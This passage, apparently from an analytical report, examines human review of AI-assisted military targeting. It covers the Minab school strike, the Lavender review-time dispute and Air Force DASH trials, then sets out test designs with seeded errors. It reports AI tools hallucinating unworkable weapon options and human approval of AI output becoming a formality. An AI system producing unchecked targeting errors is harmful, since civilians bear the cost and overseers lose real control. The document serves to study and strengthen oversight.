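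The totals also don't show whether people checked each target or how many proposals they rejected. The roughly 1,000 targets of the first 24 hours average about 42 an hour, and the 38-day total averages about 14. Checking each first-day target for six minutes would have taken 100 hours of work. Thirteen people could do that in one shift, so a large command could easily have managed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the 1,000 as targets that the software *suggested* on the first day, while most accounts say US forces struck that many. If both are right and the lists were the same, people rejected almost none of the software's suggestions.

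Reviewers may have done much of the checking before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that a fixed site of this kind would probably have come from a list that the US had compiled over decades, with scrutiny by military lawyers. Human reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If so, the pace of the first day is a poor guide to the time spent on each prepared target, though it would be a better guide for targets that the staff found during the fighting. Preparing targets years in advance helps only if somebody keeps the records current.

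### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school was in session when missiles hit it on the first morning of the war. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the attack between about 10:00 and 10:45 and reports three hits in rapid succession. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

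Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. The physical evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Fragments from the site matched Tomahawk parts, a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door that day, and no other country in the war is known to operate them. Satellite images also leave little doubt about how the building was used, because they show it had gained three public entrances and a painted sports field as well as the fence.

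Accounts of why it happened rely mostly on unnamed officials. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN story carried by KSL, two people briefed on the preliminary findings said Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information.

CNN added a more serious charge on July 7, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Cohen repeated the charge for CNN on July 16 in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of his sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

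The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarizes more of CNN's account. The target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but analysts could not update all of it before the strikes began. A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the school, but the finding never reached the database. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

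There may also have been a warning about this particular building. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier and that nobody acted on the analyst's note. Senator Tim Kaine asks in his office's *Letter to SecDef on Minab Strikes* (2026) why the school stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off. A lost note and a bypassed alert need different remedies, because connecting the databases might have saved the note but would not stop commanders from overriding a general alert.

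Official findings could settle much of this, but the Pentagon had not published any by mid-October. The independent investigator submitted a report to Central Command in April. A US official told CNN that the command needed to examine the case further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually conducts a full intelligence review after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered one as of early July, and the official said the investigation took its place. Members of Congress were pressing for the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The claim that warnings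 were bypassed therefore remains an allegation, though it is specific and comes from several sources.

### People, software and the missing check

Albergotti's sources blame people, not AI. They say analysts missed changes in the imagery and public information about the school, or failed to enter this information in the database, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Reviewers who noticed an anomaly could have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses Minab alongside earlier American strikes, including one in 2015, two years before Project Maven began, that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan.

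Other accounts suggest that the software may have played a larger role. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been "added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". This seems to conflict with Albergotti's account of a list that people had built over decades, unless the software drew its list from the older one, a possibility Just Security raises. If Maven took in the old labels without verifying them, it did not create the error, but it may have made the error look like the result of new analysis.

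Blaming people is probably right, but it doesn't rule out fault in the system as a whole, because people also decided how the databases would connect, how easily a user could dismiss an alert and how many targets the first day required. According to the sources, the software warned that records were old, but the warning changed nothing because commanders could proceed without a check.

The Minab strike could have waited. The building had been a school for about ten years and would still have been there the next day, and the attackers chose the date of the war. Analysts' time was short, as in the invented cell at 120 nominations an hour. If CNN's sources are right, commanders responded by skipping checks when they could have shortened the target list. A limit tied to review capacity would have forced them to leave unverified buildings off the list. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings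 Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) notes that US forces had in recent years relied on several intelligence sources and on teams that advised on the civilian environment. Both take staff time, so producing targets faster requires more of both.

The seconds after the first hit may have mattered. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the second and third missiles, or whether the military had programmed all three in advance. If the other two were already in the air when the first hit, the fact that the children had survived it could have changed the outcome only if someone was watching and could still divert the remaining missiles.

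### What Congress has heard

A bipartisan bill from July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The extra check is sensible but takes time, so a cell that adopted it would have to lower its limit or add reviewers. It might not have saved the school, because the error was already in the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, and an old entry there could pass as a non-AI source. The bill would also need to require recent evidence.

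Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not ensure manual control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They were probably speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's House hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission's five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. They were well qualified to explain how approval can become a formality. Congress would need the military's own records of who opened which file, and for how long, to find out how often this happens, but no one from an operational command was on the witness list.

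### The dispute over 20-second reviews in Gaza

The commission's record also includes Yuval Abraham's "Lavender" (+972 Magazine, April 2024), the source of the best-known claim about review time. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds checking a marked person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorizing a bombing.

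The Israeli military rejected this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and military directives.

A person who spends 20 seconds on each target could approve 180 an hour, 18 times the rate of a full check in the invented cell. In that time, a reviewer can confirm one fact on a screen but can't find out whether the underlying intelligence is wrong. Checking the target's sex would catch few of the errors that matter.

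The length of the final approval step doesn't show how carefully the whole staff worked. Twenty seconds might be reasonable for a commander's signature after two analysts had spent a day on the file, but it would be indefensible as the only human review, which is roughly what the officers described. The military replied by describing what its rules require, but gave no figure of its own for how long reviews took. Records of each person's work on a sample of targets, from first mark to final approval, would show which account is more accurate.

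### Whether faster analysis frees time for judgment

Defenders of these systems argue that speed helps people think. Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in March that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Stanley recalls analysts who spent 16-hour days watching drone video for tiny anomalies, and says that Maven's engineers built tools to "amplify human judgment". The argument has considerable merit. An analyst in the fifteenth hour of watching video can exercise little judgment. Software that puts the old and new pictures of a building side by side leaves the reviewer the work that people do well, and might have revealed the school in Minab.

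But the saved time can be used either to review each nomination for longer or to review more nominations. Suppose that a full check in the invented cell takes four minutes to gather files and two to judge them, and that new software cuts the gathering to one minute. If the machine still sends 60 nominations an hour, the four reviewers have four minutes for each and can spend three of them on judgment, one more than in the original full check. If commanders respond to the faster software by asking for 120 nominations an hour, the reviewers have two minutes for each, which leaves one for judgment, half the time in the original full check.

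Cooper's point about the enemy's reactions is strongest for targets that move. If a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes, a slow review may lead to deaths that a timely strike would have prevented. Attackers don't have this reason to hurry when the target is a building.

To support the claim that speed frees time for judgment, the Pentagon could publish how many minutes people spent examining the evidence for each nomination before and after the software arrived, and how many nominations each reviewer handled. It would also need to compare catch rates at the old and new volumes. If the claim is right, the minutes spent on judgment should at least hold steady as the volume grows, and the catch rate shouldn't fall. Stanley testified that the number of users had increased fourfold and daily AI data consumption eightfold. Those figures, like the speed gains in Air Force trials, are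 consistent with the time going either to judgment or to more targets.

Near misses would be informative too. In September, KESQ carried a CNN story about one, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), again based on unnamed sources. For every near miss, a service could record when somebody first had doubts, when the action stopped and how much time was left. If most were stopped with only a minute or two left, that would count against the defenders' claim, even if nobody was hurt.

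## What trials show about team performance

A trial can show that a staff works faster with software without showing whether the two together do better than the software alone. To find out, testers have to run the same cases with people alone, with the machine alone, and with the team.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone 73%. People who saw the AI's prediction before making the final choice were right 69% of the time. Comparing only people with and without the AI would have shown a gain of 14 percentage points, but not that the AI was more accurate alone.

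Vaccaro and colleagues use *augmentation* to describe a team that outperforms people alone, and *synergy* for one that outperforms both people alone and the machine alone. They accept augmentation as a suitable measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as it may in targeting. But testers still need to run the machine alone, even if nobody would field it that way, to tell whether human reviewers remove the machine's errors or mostly add their own.

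Whether the team outperforms the machine alone can also depend on how testers weight different errors. In the invented review cell, six reviewers doing full checks lower the share of correct decisions from the machine's 95% to 89.5%. Each hour they stop 2.4 wrong nominations but also reject 5.7 right ones, so they improve the outcome if passing a wrong nomination does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Testers should agree on the relative weight of these errors with the commander before they see the results.

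### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. Software teams build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, and the battle managers try the tools in simulated combat. After the first event, in April 2025, the Air Force reported that a command staff had made decisions seven times faster, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

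DASH 2, in July 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon system for a target that the crew had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team that runs the series, recalled in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software generated ten options in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. But some of the software's options were unworkable. In his example, it proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He thought that two weeks had been too little time to build in checks, and that people would have to confirm the options for the foreseeable future.

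The Department of War's official release, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), was much more enthusiastic. In it, Colonel Jonathan Zall said that DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". The release reported that the software was about as accurate as people and that two vendors had each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour.

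Claude and the release could both be right. If the software errs as often as people do but offers three times as many options, the crew also gets three times as many bad ones. According to the release, one vendor's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and a single fix would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be unworkable, and a crew that spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check all 6,000. The software ranked its options, so a crew would look mostly at the top few. The share of top-ranked options that worked would therefore be more useful than the overall share, but neither Claude nor the release gives it.

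The speed figures don't agree either. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said the machines were sixteen times faster and produced thirty times as many solutions. Claude's figures imply that they were 120 times faster and produced about three times as many. The two officers may have been describing different runs or timing different parts of the work.

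### What the 97% measures

In DASH 3, in September 2025, seven software teams built tools that drafted courses of action for US, Canadian and British crews. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

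The 97% is the score of the best of several tools working alone, while the 48% appears to describe people in general. Picking the best tool after scoring makes the software look better than it is. Suppose all seven tools produced workable plans 90% of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each. At least one tool would almost certainly score 95% or more by luck, and there would be a 60% chance of at least one scoring 100%. The Air Force would need to test the winner again on new problems to find out how good it is.

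Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the crews problems outside their normal training, spanning air, sea, space and cyberspace. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the human crews had to remember under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. A crew planning an ordinary airstrike with familiar data would probably have scored well above 48%. Some of the software's advantage is still real, because tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war.

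According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force evaluated the plans. The published accounts don't identify the judges or report whether they knew which plans came from software. This matters because the Air Force was also running the program, and "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion. Retyping all the plans in one format would have helped hide their source, and having two outside planners judge each plan would have shown how often planners agreed. The judges' standard may also have left out much of what a commander cares about, since a plan can be viable, with enough fuel for the aircraft and weapons that fit the target, and still be a bad idea.

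According to Claude's account, weather was the weak point in DASH 2, and DASH 3 didn't properly test whether the developers had fixed it. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This practice, known as *white carding*, tests whether a planner can work around a closed airfield, but not whether software can work out from a cloud report that an infrared weapon won't detect its target. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in DASH 3, but a plan with no invented facts can still fail because it overlooks the clouds.

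### The missing team score

According to a Department of War release, the final demonstrations in DASH 2 compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. Neither the release nor Henley's article on DASH 3 gives a quality score for the crews that used the tools. The public can therefore compare people against the machine but can't tell how good their joint plans were.

The joint plans may have been worse than the machine's. Suppose a crew uses the tool that is right 97% of the time. The crew rejects half of its unworkable plans and 10% of its workable ones, and replaces them with its own plans, which work 48% of the time. (The rejection rates are invented.) About 93% of the team's plans would then work, compared with 48% for people alone and 97% for the machine alone.

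If the crew replaced each rejected plan with the machine's next suggestion, about 98% of the team's plans would work, assuming the machine's errors were independent. They often wouldn't be, since a tool that fails to account for clouds in one plan will probably do the same in the next.

To calculate the real figure, testers would need the crews' catch rate and the rate at which they rejected good plans. The Air Force's releases on DASH 2, DASH 3 and the two 2026 events described below include neither. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" that gave her crew a starting point. This suggests that crews edited plans as well as accepting or rejecting them, so testers would also have to score plans before and after editing. Testers would find it hard to estimate a catch rate for the best tool without seeding errors, because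 it produced only about three unworkable plans per hundred.

### MASH and the summer of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool in sequence at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). The first recommended possible actions against a target, the second ranked the aircraft, weapons or other means of carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces and timing to make a full plan. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

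Making the tools work together was an engineering achievement, but a chain of tools can also pass errors along. If each of three tools is right 97% of the time, and any error spoils the plan, only 91% of plans will be sound unless somebody corrects the errors along the way. Breaking Defense reports that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan. If each of the 13 steps were right 97% of the time, only 67% of plans would be sound without corrections. People could help a lot by checking between steps, where errors are easier to find than in a finished plan, though each check would use up some of the time saved.

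The best-known result from MASH is one officer's impression. Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that with the tool they completed five or six. By then the team had also had another week of practice. To separate the effect of the tool from that of practice, half of the crews would have to start with the tool and half without it. The comparison also doesn't show how many of the five or six plans were sound.

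Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way and that initial trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). Henley's official account, *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, mentions a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week but gives no figures for errors or viability.

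A Space Force officer led the crew in another DASH in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, released in September, describes a better comparison, in which the crew did baseline runs and then runs with the vendors' tools while software measured their process in real time. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the Air Force Research Laboratory, concluded that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) adds that some of the workload data came from the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit. Neither account reports whether operators used the freed attention to find more errors, and the release gives no final results from MASH.

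These events differ from war in ways that probably favor the team. At MASH, developers sat directly behind the crews and changed the software in response to their complaints. In DASH 2, some vendors ran through the simulation while airmen coached them. A crew in a real command post can't count on having developers on hand. The crews were also helping to design the tools they evaluated, which may have made them more lenient. The July scenario included changes in the rules of engagement, but the release doesn't mention an enemy who cut links or planted false data. Two weeks is also probably too short for complacency to set in.

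The short schedule may also have put the machines at a disadvantage, since companies with more than two weeks would presumably fix many of the errors. DASH is better understood as a way to find out what to build, which is largely how the Air Force officers in charge describe it. Ohlund said none of the companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. The results are good evidence that software can produce many plausible options very quickly, but weak evidence about the decisions a crew would make with it in combat.

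### When combinations beat both partners

Research outside the military gives a better idea of how adding a person changes the result. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

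| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

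On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone. In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. The small gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

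The team did best where people were better at the task than the AI. The hotel-review researchers used the same design for identifying birds in photographs. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Nguyen, Colombatto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions*, likewise attribute the rarity of synergy in supervised robot missions to poor judgment about when to accept advice. But part of the pattern may arise simply because a much better machine leaves a person few wrong answers to fix.

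Reviewing nominations from an accurate machine is a decision task in which the AI may well be the stronger partner, so the meta-analysis suggests that human review will lower overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. Drafting courses of action is closer to a creation task, so there is more reason to hope that the team will outperform either partner alone.

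Results also varied widely around the average. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the subtasks between people and AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few experiments the true effect could be anywhere from a moderate loss to a large gain. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference on average.

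Models have become much better since mid-2023, which could shift the results in either direction. A stronger AI will outperform people working alone at more tasks, and in the meta-analysis, adding a person lowered performance on such tasks. But generative models do much more open-ended work, and only about 10% of the results in the meta-analysis came from creation tasks. Newer models can also take over a whole subtask, such as comparing every record with its latest image, so that people can do the parts they are better at.

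The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a more hopeful result. In a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone. People and AI made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out. A targeting cell would get less of this benefit if its reviewers relied on the machine's own databases.

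### Changing only the person's role

Simulations at George Washington University suggest that how a military service combines people and AI can matter as much as which software it chooses. In the simulations, a ground vehicle has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone photographs each road, and either the AI or a human expert judges whether it is clear. The AI takes one minute but is unreliable on some terrain, while the expert is more consistent but takes 30 minutes. If the vehicle meets a mine, clearing it takes another 40 minutes.

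In an early version, a simulated person looked at the AI's confidence in each judgment and sent the doubtful pictures to the expert. Singh and Szajnfarber, in *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting*, give these averages:

| Arrangement | Time to cross | Mines hit per trip |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 minutes | 0.26 |
| AI, with doubtful cases sent to the expert | 101.8 minutes | 0 |
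| Expert alone | 212 minutes | 0 |

The combination was as safe as the expert and took half as long. (Another slide gives 137 minutes for the expert alone, which would still be slower than the combination.) Compared with the AI alone, the combination added about 100 minutes of travel for each mine avoided. A commander can weigh that extra time against the risk directly, which is harder to do with only an accuracy score.

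This success depended on the AI being less confident when it was more likely to be wrong. If it had been confident but wrong about a buried mine, the person would have had no reason to send the picture to the expert.

Singh and Szajnfarber's *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (2025) covers the later version with roadside bombs, in which changing only the person's role significantly altered the results. The person had to approve the AI's judgments in one arrangement and could veto a route in another. In a third, the AI could overrule the person when it was clearly more confident. Some combinations fell outside the range between the human-only and AI-only results, so testers can't measure only those two and assume that the team's result will be somewhere in between.

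The simulated people weren't very lifelike. In the approval arrangement, for example, the person demanded less confidence after each correct AI judgment and 20% more after a bomb. Real reviewers also get bored, worry about their careers and misread pictures. Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, found that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, so a wrong assumption about behavior could change which one looks best. The dissertation presents the test bed as a way to choose which arrangements to test with people. For the review cell, engineers could simulate a dozen ways of dividing the work in an afternoon, then test the best two with real reviewers to see whether they behave as the simulation assumed.

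## Designing a test of the whole team

Tests with real reviewers take more planning than tests of software alone. Singh and Szajnfarber point out that testing has concentrated on the machine's performance and reliability rather than on how it is combined with its operators. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out many of the steps of a fuller test. Its scope excludes decision aids that don't act physically, but its planning method suits them too. The guidebook describes the Pentagon's models and measures of human-machine teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", so testers will have to work out part of the method themselves.

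### The mission, the decisions and the crews

Testers start by writing down the mission and the decisions that people must keep. In the invented review cell, the mission might be to send planners sound targets from one area during an eight-hour shift. People must keep the decisions to pass or reject a nomination, recall one they have passed, add a place to the no-strike list, and stop the machine.

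Each decision needs a definition of failure that an observer could apply, such as "a wrong nomination leaves the cell, and nobody recalls it before the launch." If the definition is "the crew loses situational awareness," the testers also need to specify how they will measure it. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) note in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that programs often require systems to maintain or improve situational awareness, although there is no standard way to quantify it. The testers should also set the passing score before the test, because afterwards they will know which score the system can reach.

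The scope of the test depends partly on whether the machine needs a person's consent to act. If it does, the Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems advises testers to concentrate on whether the interface lets people make informed decisions. If the machine proceeds unless someone vetoes it, testers should also examine whether it detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether those people respond effectively.

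The testers then choose crews. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has a framework for testing how people work with AI, which the Department of Defense summarizes in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems. Under this framework, testers should evaluate training with representative users, not with engineers, contractors or "golden" (hand-picked) crews. Suppose three wrong nominations arrive each hour, and typical reviewers catch 80% of them while the best catch 95%. With enough staff to check everything, typical reviewers would pass 0.6 wrong nominations an hour, but a test using only the best would predict 0.15. Experts also know how to work around a confusing display, so their results may not reveal its faults.

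Testers can't easily correct for an unusual crew afterwards. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, write in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Choosing intact crews at random from the units that will use the system, including night shifts and recent arrivals, is safer. These crews should take the same course as any other operator and, unlike those in the Air Force's DASH experiments, should not have helped design the software.

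### Scenarios and seeded errors

The scenario should run the actual software on recorded imagery whose contents other sources have confirmed. Testers could more easily write a list of nominations in advance, but the list couldn't change in response to what the crew does. The session also has to include long stretches in which nothing is wrong.

The machine will make some errors of its own in this material, but probably too few of the ones that matter most. Testers therefore add *seeded errors*, which are wrong outputs placed on purpose to see whether the operators catch them. A useful set varies in what it takes to notice the error:

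| Seeded error | Invented example | What frequent misses suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | In a clear image, the machine labels a tractor as a missile launcher | Reviewers aren't looking, or have no time to look |
| Subtle | It labels a crane truck as a launcher, and only the wheelbase gives it away | Reviewers need better images or more practice |
| Plausible but out of date | It labels a building as a barracks from a nine-year-old entry that someone reformatted last month; the building is now a clinic | Reviewers trust the record, or can't reach newer evidence |

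A test that includes only obvious AI errors would overstate how well the team performs. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 111 novice medical students. Plausible but misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Novices are probably easier to mislead than trained analysts, so the size of the effect may differ for analysts.

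Testers should report the catch rate for each type of error separately, because a high overall rate can hide a low rate for one type. Suppose a crew catches 95% of obvious errors, 80% of subtle ones and 30% of outdated ones. If the machine's real errors are 50% obvious, 40% subtle and 10% outdated, the crew catches 82.5% overall but misses 70% of the outdated errors, such as those involving former barracks.

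Every seeded error needs a correct answer that two experienced analysts, working separately and without a time limit, can find from sources available to the crew. If the analysts can't find it, a miss reflects the limits of the data rather than the crew's performance. The set also needs correct nominations that look odd, such as a real launcher under a farm tarpaulin. Without these, a crew could score perfectly by rejecting everything that looks unusual.

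Seeding more errors gives testers more results, but reviewers who keep finding errors become more suspicious than they would be in service. Suppose testers make 20% of nominations wrong instead of 5%. In the signal detection model, a reviewer with the same ability (a d' of 2.1) and the same view of how bad each kind of mistake is should now reject on weaker evidence. At the best threshold for each error rate, her catch rate rises from 80% to 94%, and her false rejection rate rises from 10% to 29%. Her extra vigilance would disappear after the test, so the results would overstate how many errors she catches in service.

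In the sessions that decide whether the system passes, seeded errors and the machine's own errors should together make up about the same share of nominations as errors do in normal use. If a crew sees 60 nominations an hour and 5% are wrong, it takes three hours and 20 minutes to encounter ten errors. At 1%, it would take almost 17 hours. Testers who don't have that much time can run extra sessions with more errors to find out which types crews miss, as long as they keep those results out of the passing score.

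The staff who talk to the crew shouldn't know which nominations are seeded, or they may reveal it. Each crew needs a different set of seeded nominations, because people talk between sessions. If any part of the test uses live systems, every seeded nomination must carry a hidden tag that stops it before it reaches the strike planners, and someone has to test that block before the test begins.

### A matrix of conditions

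A good result on an ordinary day says little about a day when the link fails. In its simplest form, the test matrix changes one thing at a time:

| Condition | What the testers change | What they hope to see |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing: current records, working links, 60 nominations an hour | The baseline for the other rows |
| Old data | They swap some records for versions several years old and leave recent edit dates on them | Reviewers look for newer evidence or hold the nomination |
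| Lost link | They cut the image feed, or the line to the planners, without warning | The machine shows the loss and starts nothing new; the crew sends recalls another way |
| Deception | An opposing team sets out decoys and plants false reports | Reviewers look for signs that separate a decoy from the real thing |
| Unfamiliar situation | They move the scenario to terrain and equipment that neither machine nor crew has seen | The machine warns that it is outside its operating boundaries, and the crew checks more |
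| Overload | They double the flow to 120 an hour | The crew limits the intake or takes the gravest cases first, and records what it left out |

Engineers should do part of this work before any crew arrives, so that reviewers don't spend their time discovering that a cut link crashes the whole display. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes *failure path testing*, in which testers give software invalid inputs, break its network connection or limit its memory, and check that it fails in a controlled way and gives a clear message.

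Deception is the hardest row to fill in well. Testers can copy decoys they know about, but the same guidebook warns that adversaries hide their plans and capabilities and mislead others about them. An opposing team that may try anything within the scenario is a better source of surprises than a script, but a good score still shows only that the crew coped with what that team thought of.

Real failures also occur together. Jamming can cut a link and leave the crew with old data. When the link returns, the backlog causes overload. The five disruptions in the table can be combined in 32 ways, including none and all of them, which is too many to test properly. A sensible test runs each disruption alone and adds one or two combinations with a common cause, such as the jamming sequence.

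If every crew met the conditions in the order of the table, testers couldn't tell the effects of overload from those of tiredness or practice. They can instead write six orders, so that every condition comes first once, second once and so on, and assign the same number of crews to each order. At ten errors per condition, each crew would need a little over 18 hours, spread across three shifts.

In each condition, testers need to score the people alone and the machine alone as well as the team. Scoring the machine takes almost no extra work, because testers can count its errors in the same recordings.

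### What to measure

The CDAO framework names 13 concepts that affect whether people can use an AI system well. They cover understanding the situation and the machine, deciding whether to rely on it, and directing it. The examples on the right apply them to the invented cell:

| Concept | What testers might do |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Have reviewers predict what the machine will nominate |
| Boundary awareness | Ask them where the machine is known to be unreliable |
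| Situational awareness | Pause the scenario and ask what is waiting and what has changed |
| Information quality: objectivity | Compare the facts and uncertainties on the screen with the truth |
| Information quality: utility | See whether those facts help reviewers to decide |
| Information quality: interpretability | See whether reviewers read them correctly when the queue surges |
| Explainable AI | Remove the explanations for half of the crews and compare catch rates |
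| Trust and reliance | Compare both with the machine's accuracy in each condition |
| Emergence | Run unscripted sessions and follow up anything unexpected |
| Workload | Measure it on normal and overloaded shifts |
| Function allocation | Compare the written division of work with what people and machine did |
| Usability | Time common actions, such as rejecting and recalling |
| Training quality | Give ordinary crews the ordinary course, then test them |

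The framework recommends behavioral tests, surveys and interviews, because each can reveal what the others miss. Suppose the log shows that a reviewer rejected the former barracks. That counts as catching the error, but in the interview she may explain that she rejected it because the picture was blurred and never noticed the date of the record. With a sharper picture, she would have approved it. The office says that researchers still need to develop survey scales for several concepts, and it found no ready-made measures for explainable AI or emergence.

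The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley introduced in 1988, is an established way to measure awareness. Testers freeze a simulation at moments the crew can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. In the review cell they might ask which nomination has the oldest record, what that implies about the building, and which strike will soon be too late to recall. These questions correspond in order to Endsley's steps of perceiving, understanding and projecting.

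SAGAT can identify a reviewer who feels well informed but isn't. However, a reviewer who can't remember a date may know where to find it, which is often enough, and one who answers correctly may still fail to act. The questions also show crews what the testers care about, so crews may watch the dates more closely after the first freeze. Testers should run some sessions without pauses and compare the catch rates with those from the paused sessions. For work that can't stop, a guide titled *situation awareness* describes live probes, which are questions asked while people work. These intrude less but allow fewer questions.

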